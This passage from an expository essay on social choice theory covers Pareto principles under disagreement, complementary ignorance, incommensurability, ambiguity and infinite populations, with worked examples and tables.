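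The condition is meant to exclude bets while allowing useful ways of sharing risk. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose an initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but offers to put up the $1 million for half the profit. By his estimate, his expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million, or $800,000. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because Barry would accept it at any probability above one sixth, and Agnes, who risks nothing, would accept it at any probability above zero.

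The conditions give different answers in these cases:

| Does the agreement count? | Ann and Bob's gamble | The duel | The start-up | Ann's private bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted Pareto | No | No | No | No |
| Levi's robust preferences | No | No | Yes | No |
| No-betting Pareto | No | No | Yes | Yes |

One can check part of the no-betting condition without knowing anyone's beliefs. A shared belief that favours the option exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, there is some state in which the option gives a higher weighted total of utility than the alternative. Ann and Bob's gamble fails this test with equal weights, because it gives a total of 1 in both states and z gives 1.2. The test could be useful to a regulator who knows how much risk a pension fund should take but not what its managers expect from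 the market.

But a change can fail the condition even when each of its steps passes. Ann's private bet with the bookmaker passes, because it affects only Ann and her own belief justifies it. Bob's opposite bet then passes for the same reason. But making both bets instead of neither fails, because Ann's bet is justified only if the probability of state 1 is above two thirds, and Bob's only if it is below one third. Together, they lose £1 to the bookmaker whatever happens. This looks like a good reason to stop them if they are a married couple with a joint account, but if they are strangers, it is less clear that anyone should add up their gains and losses.

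The restricted condition and the no-betting condition serve different purposes. A country deciding whether to build nuclear power stations needs a ranking of its options, and averaging people's beliefs and utilities provides one. The no-betting condition only determines whether a particular agreement counts as an improvement, so it suits private trades better than public decisions.

It may be too strict for people who can't settle on a single probability, as Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) find in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone considers the same range of probabilities. For example, suppose Ann and Bob both think the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither is then willing to say that z is better than the gamble, but Ann holds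 back because state 1 might be likely, and Bob because it might be unlikely.

### Complementary ignorance

Two people can have the same tastes and assign the same probability to every relevant event, yet still be wrong to agree on a choice because each lacks information the other has. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*. In their example, someone draws a card from a shuffled pack with a single Joker. Two friends can bet together that the card is the Joker or that it is an ordinary card, and they will share any winnings equally. One privately learns that the card isn't from a black suit, and the other that it isn't from a red suit. Each now thinks there is about a 96% chance of an ordinary card, so both prefer to bet on that. But their combined information rules out every ordinary card, so the card must be the Joker.

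None of the repairs helps here. The friends have the same tastes and give the same probability to the only event that matters for the bets, so the restricted Pareto condition requires society to share their preference. Each friend would also keep that preference under the other's probabilities, so it is robust and satisfies the no-betting condition. Averaging their beliefs gives the Joker a 4% chance, although their combined information makes it certain. The case resembles that of the two detectives who had each ruled out a different suspect, except that here averaging gives the wrong answer.

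Mongin's earlier essay has a similar example with an urn. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball thinks the probability of this is 10%, because the other ball would also have to be white. Someone who drew a black ball thinks it is 90%. If both people report 10%, the observer can work out that both balls were white, and so should be certain that the number was even, even though both people think this is unlikely.

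Defenders of averaging might reply that it applies only to the beliefs people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that this distinction is partly a matter of convention, since people have nearly always learned something by the time a government asks for their views. They think it matters more whether the observer can work out what lies behind people's probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that in cases like the card bet, the information is visible in the beliefs. One friend assigns zero probability to every black card, and the other to every red card. A planner who knows enough about their beliefs to apply the restricted condition can therefore see that only the Joker is left.

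Mongin and Pivato's proposal divides uncertainty into two parts. People may disagree about the probabilities for one part, such as who will win an election, but accept the same probabilities for the other, such as the result of a coin toss. The planner respects unanimous preferences about gambles on the coin once the election result is fixed, but not about gambles on the election. Social utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the planner's probabilities for the election can be unrelated to anyone else's.

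This avoids the mistake in the card example, because the planner is free to conclude that the card is the Joker. But the theory doesn't require that conclusion, and a planner who ignored both friends and kept to the original 2% would satisfy all the conditions. Mongin and Pivato accept that their proposal doesn't fully solve the problem, and say only that it doesn't force a wrong answer.

The two friends could solve the problem themselves by telling each other what they know before they bet. In the urn example, each person would only need to hear the other's probability to realise that two white balls had been drawn. This may not work for Ann and Bob, who could share all their evidence and still disagree about state 1.

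## Can the principle be extended beyond full agreement and finite groups?

Pairwise unanimity doesn't apply if even one evaluator has no preference between the two options. A rule that ignores such evaluators and follows the rest would be much more useful, but it can produce cycles even when all the others agree. Evaluators sometimes have no preference because they can't compare the options, which is different from finding them equally good.

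### Agreement among all but one

If all but one person must agree and the last person may object, cycles are easy to find. In the earlier example with ten voters and ten options, nine of the ten preferred each option to the next, and nine preferred the last option to the first. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, considers a milder extension, in which the last person doesn't object. Under the *minimal almost weak Pareto* principle, x is socially better than y if n − 1 of the n people who might exist strictly prefer x and the last person doesn't prefer y. She may be indifferent, or she may exist in only one of the two states, as when a road safety policy affects how many people die.

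Sakamoto proves that this principle leads to cycles, even if it applies to only one value of n. With three people, the proof uses these six states, where the numbers are utilities and a dash means that the person doesn't exist:

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| s₂ | 4 | 2 | – |
| s₃ | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| s₄ | 2 | – | 4 |
| s₅ | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| s₆ | – | 4 | 2 |

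In each state, two people are better off than in the next, and the third person exists in only one of the two. The same holds for s₆ and s₁, so each state is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Over the full cycle, each person loses a point four times, then disappears and comes back with 5. The principle counts the losses but not the gain, because it treats existence and nonexistence as incomparable.

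A larger group doesn't remove the cycle. With 1,000 people, the same pattern has 2,000 states, and each step has 999 supporters. The philosopher Larry Temkin gave a cycle with only three states in 1987, but just one person out of three supported each step, so one could attribute that cycle to the lack of support.

If the last person were always indifferent, there would be no cycle, because the principle would then follow from strong Pareto.

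A similar principle for indifference also fails. It requires society to be indifferent between two states whenever n − 1 people are indifferent and the last person has no preference. Suppose everyone starts at utility 10, and we remove one person, bring her back with 11, and then do the same with everyone else in turn. Society must be indifferent at every step, so if its indifference is transitive, it can't prefer the state where everyone has 11 to the one where everyone has 10.

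One way to make existence and non-existence comparable is to set a *critical level* of utility, above which an extra life makes society better. But if the level is low, a vast population just above it can be better than a smaller, much happier one. If it is high, a large population with happy lives slightly below it is worse than a single person exactly at that level.

Society could instead rely on people's own preferences about whether to exist. But nobody can ask future people, and the resulting principle would favour poor people who barely want to exist over rich people who would rather not exist. Models in applied economics often avoid the problem by assuming everyone has the same preferences, which Sakamoto considers the solution furthest from the spirit of the Pareto principle.

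Sen recommended leaving some states unranked. Sakamoto objects that this gives everyone a kind of veto. If society treats people alike and doesn't compare one person's utility with another's, it can avoid cycles only by sometimes refusing to follow n − 1 people who agree. It must refuse in at least one of two cases: when the remaining person exists only in the state the others prefer, or when she exists only in the state they reject. Some of these vetoes seem right. If 999 people would each gain a penny from a policy under which the last person dies, their agreement shouldn't settle the matter. It is harder to see why she should be able to block a state in which she has a good life and everyone else is better off.

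One could also treat a state with nearly unanimous support as only "almost better". Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that this relation, unlike "better", isn't transitive, and compare it to Condorcet's paradox. They use it to resist a series of small steps from one population to another that seems much worse. Society could then accept every step in the table without contradiction, but would still need another way to choose a state.

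### When someone can't compare the options

These cycles can also arise without non-existence. In another of Sakamoto's examples, three gifted people could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist. None can say which career would be better for her, but each can tell a more successful version of a career from a less successful one. Six ways of assigning the careers then form a cycle like the one above.

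The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* defines two options as *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. If two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make it better than the other, but if they are incommensurable, the raise may still not make it better.

Hedden (2024), in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that many well-known writers state strong Pareto without distinguishing "at least as good" from "not worse". The usual principle is that x is better than y if it is better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone else. The other version requires only that x be *not worse* for everyone else. The two are equivalent if everyone can compare all the options. Otherwise the "not worse" version is stronger, because it also applies when x and y are incommensurable for some people. Hedden calls it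 *super-strong Pareto* and rejects it because it leads to cycles.

Two people are enough to show this. Let A and B be two careers, and let A+ and B+ be slightly better versions of them. Both people prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but neither can compare a version of A with a version of B.

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Who prefers it to the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | A+ | B | Person 1, who gets A+ instead of A |
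| t₂ | A | A+ | Person 2, who gets A+ instead of A |
| t₃ | B+ | A | Person 1, who gets B+ instead of B |
| t₄ | B | B+ | Person 2, who gets B+ instead of B in t₁ |

In every comparison, the other person switches between the two careers, so neither state is worse for her. Super-strong Pareto therefore ranks t₁ above t₂, t₂ above t₃, t₃ above t₄, and t₄ above t₁. Ordinary strong Pareto ranks none of these pairs. With two people, n − 1 is 1, so this is also the smallest case of Sakamoto's theorem.

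Super-strong Pareto is tempting because of what Hedden and Muñoz (2023) call the "No Objection Argument" in *Dimensions of value*. If x is better than y for someone, that counts in favour of x, and if x isn't worse for anyone, nobody can object to it, so x must be better overall. They apply the same reasoning to one person's choice between a trip to the beach and brunch with friends, where the beach is cheaper and the two are incommensurable in every other respect. The argument implies that the beach is better overall, which seems too quick, since a small saving shouldn't settle a comparison between such different pleasures.

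Hedden and Muñoz reply that incommensurability in some respect can count against the claim that the beach is *better*, but it is no objection to *choosing* the beach. The same reply works for the four states in the table. The two people could reasonably choose any of them, and the cycle arises only if every acceptable choice has to be an improvement.

Hedden explains the mistake in terms of breaking ties. One person's preference can break the tie between two states that are equally good for everyone else, but if the states are incommensurable for the others, there is no tie to break. If Hedden is right, several influential arguments, including some in population ethics and some about collective action, fail because they depend on the stronger principle. The same applies to the philosopher John Broome's argument that options can't be incommensurable in this way. Hedden thinks this argument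 assumes its conclusion.

The weaker principle is less decisive. If a policy makes a million people better off but moves one person from career A to career B, strong Pareto doesn't apply. The group can still prefer the policy for some other reason, such as the size of the gains.

### When nobody endorses an option

A unanimity condition can apply even when some people can't compare two options. Suppose Ann thinks g is better than f, and Bob can't compare them. They don't share a preference for g, but neither of them ranks f at least as high as g. Kurata and Nakamura propose a condition, which they call *Pareto\**, that if nobody ranks f at least as high as g, then society doesn't either.

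When everyone, including society, can compare all the options, this condition is the same as pairwise unanimity. But if nobody can compare f and g, it applies in both directions, and society has to leave them unranked.

Pareto\* is too strong when people are unsure about probabilities. In the earlier case where Ann and Bob both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 possible for state 1, neither ranks the sure outcome z at least as high as the gamble, so under Pareto\* society may not either. But a society that weights them equally must rank z higher, whatever the probability.

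Kurata and Nakamura prove that this problem is general. Under Pareto\*, society can give weight to several people's tastes only if they all assign the same precise probabilities. If anyone whose tastes count considers a range of probabilities, nobody else's tastes can count. The theorem assumes that for each person there are two outcomes between which only she has a preference.

They therefore limit the condition to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. Suppose a reform would give both Ann and Bob 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, compared with 0 under the status quo. The reform is worthwhile only if the probability of state 1 is at least 0.7. Ann thinks this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, so she can't decide. Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so he is against the reform. Since neither of them ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo, society mustn't either,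 so it can't adopt Ann's most optimistic figure of 0.8.

More generally, if we take one probability from each person's range, society's range must include some weighted average of them. In this example, including any one value from 0.3 to 0.6 is enough, because it lies between every probability Ann considers possible and every one Bob does. But if both people's ranges ran from 0.2 to 0.8, we could take any value in that range from both of them, and society would have to include it, so society would have to keep the whole range.

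The usual Pareto condition, limited in the same way, works in the opposite direction. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that it prevents society from adding probabilities that aren't averages of those its members consider possible. It still lets society drop some probabilities that everyone takes seriously. Under both conditions, a society whose members all share the same range of probabilities must adopt exactly that range.

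People can also be unsure about their tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities but that each person has a set of utility functions. A person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if all her functions agree. Pareto\* then holds exactly when, whichever function is taken from each person, society's set includes a weighted sum of those functions, up to a change of scale. The theorem assumes that everyone's functions rank some pair of outcomes in the same order.

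One direction of the proof is short. If nobody ranks f at least as high as g, each person has some utility function that favours g. Society's utility functions include a weighted sum of these, which also favours g, so society can't rank f at least as high as g. The condition doesn't have to be limited to shared tastes, because people who accept the same probabilities can't agree through opposite beliefs that offset their opposite tastes.

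For example, suppose a scheme for cleaner air would cost Ann and Bob £100 each, and each thinks the cleaner air is worth somewhere between £50 and £150 to them. The usual Pareto condition would allow a planner to value it at £120 for each of them and approve the scheme, but Pareto\* requires the planner to remain as undecided as Ann and Bob are.

Someone still has to decide whether to go ahead. For uncertain probabilities, Kurata and Nakamura discuss starting with the incomplete ranking and completing it with another rule, such as comparing the lowest expected utility of each option. The completed ranking no longer satisfies Pareto\*, but it is based on beliefs that reflect everyone's doubts.

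### Infinite populations

Economists often evaluate policies as if there will always be another generation. With infinitely many people, strong Pareto can conflict with the idea that it shouldn't matter who gets which utility. Suppose there is one person for every integer. Everyone from person 1 upward has utility 1, and everyone else has 0. Then person 0 also gets 1:

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
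|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The change helps one person and harms nobody, so by strong Pareto it is an improvement. But it also shifts the pattern one place to the left. Under full *anonymity*, rearranging the same utilities among people makes no difference, so the two states are equally good. This conflict can't arise in a finite group, because helping one person there changes how many people have each utility.

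One response is to give up anonymity and give later generations less weight. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the total is always finite and any generation's gain increases it. *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026) describes such discounting as a typical way to evaluate infinite streams of income or utility. But a discounted total favours people merely for living earlier, and Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that someone's position in time shouldn't matter.

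A weaker condition, *finite anonymity*, covers only rearrangements that move finitely many people. The shift in the table moves infinitely many, so the contradiction disappears. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. However, Goodman and Lederman (2024) explain in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. Also, no formula that gives each state a number can satisfy both conditions. According to *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), this is true even if there are only two possible utility levels.

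Many economists therefore accept incomplete rankings. The *catching-up* criterion puts people in a fixed order, usually by generation, and compares running totals. One state is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high from some point onwards. If the utilities are 1, 0, 1, 0, … in one state and 0, 1, 0, 1, … in another, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, …, so the first state is better. But swapping each pair of neighbours reverses the result. The criterion therefore depends on the order even though it satisfies finite anonymity. This dependence is a serious problem if a single generation can contain infinitely many people with no natural order.

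Goodman and Lederman prefer *permutation invariance*. If w is at least as good as v, this must remain true when we rearrange the people in the same way in both states. The condition allows us to call the change in the table an improvement, even though the pattern stays the same, as long as we judge the corresponding change in any rearranged population the same way.

However, permutation invariance and strong Pareto together make a complete ranking impossible. Goodman and Lederman credit this result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Let w give utility 1 to people with odd numbers and 0 to everyone else, and let v do the opposite. If either were better, swapping the two groups would make the other better, so neither can be better. Suppose they are equally good, and let w⁻ be like w except that one odd-numbered person gets 0. By strong Pareto, w is better than w⁻, so v is also better than w⁻.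 But infinitely many people still have utility 1 in w⁻, so we can swap them with the even-numbered people. This turns v into w⁻ and w⁻ into v, so w⁻ must also be better than v, which is a contradiction. Therefore w and v must be unranked.

One proposal is to rank two states by adding up each person's gain or loss between them, but only if the order of addition doesn't affect which comes out ahead. Goodman and Lederman prove that if there are only two utility levels, this *sum ranking* makes every comparison that any ranking can make under strong Pareto and permutation invariance. The same is true when each state contains finitely many utility levels, if we also assume that averaging two states with the same third state never reverses their order. They acknowledge that this extra assumption excludes some egalitarian views.

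The sum ranking counts the change in the table as an improvement, because the gains and losses add up to 1. It also ranks helping five people above helping three others by the same amount. But it can't rank an outcome where nine people out of every ten have utility 1 against one where only the tenth does, because both groups are infinite and a rearrangement can exchange them. The incompleteness is therefore considerable, and Goodman and Lederman's theorem shows that nobody can reduce it without giving up one of the assumptions.

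Another response keeps full anonymity and weakens the Pareto principle. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, only require a change to count as an improvement if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. This condition doesn't apply to the table, where only one person gains. They prove that a numerical measure can satisfy it and finite anonymity exactly when the possible utilities contain no sequence that, like the integers, goes up forever in one direction and down forever in the other. The possible utilities can therefore be the whole numbers from 1 upwards, but not the fractions between 0 and 1, which include …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

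When such a measure exists, it can also satisfy full anonymity. When utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi's measure ranks a state higher if fewer people are at level 1. If two states have the same finite number of people at level 1, it compares how many are at level 2, and so on. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026), in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, also found a measure that combines full anonymity with some sensitivity to people's gains.

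However, Dubey and Laguzzi's measure ranks two states as equally good whenever infinitely many people are at the lowest level in both, even if infinitely many other people are much better off in one of them and nobody is worse off there.
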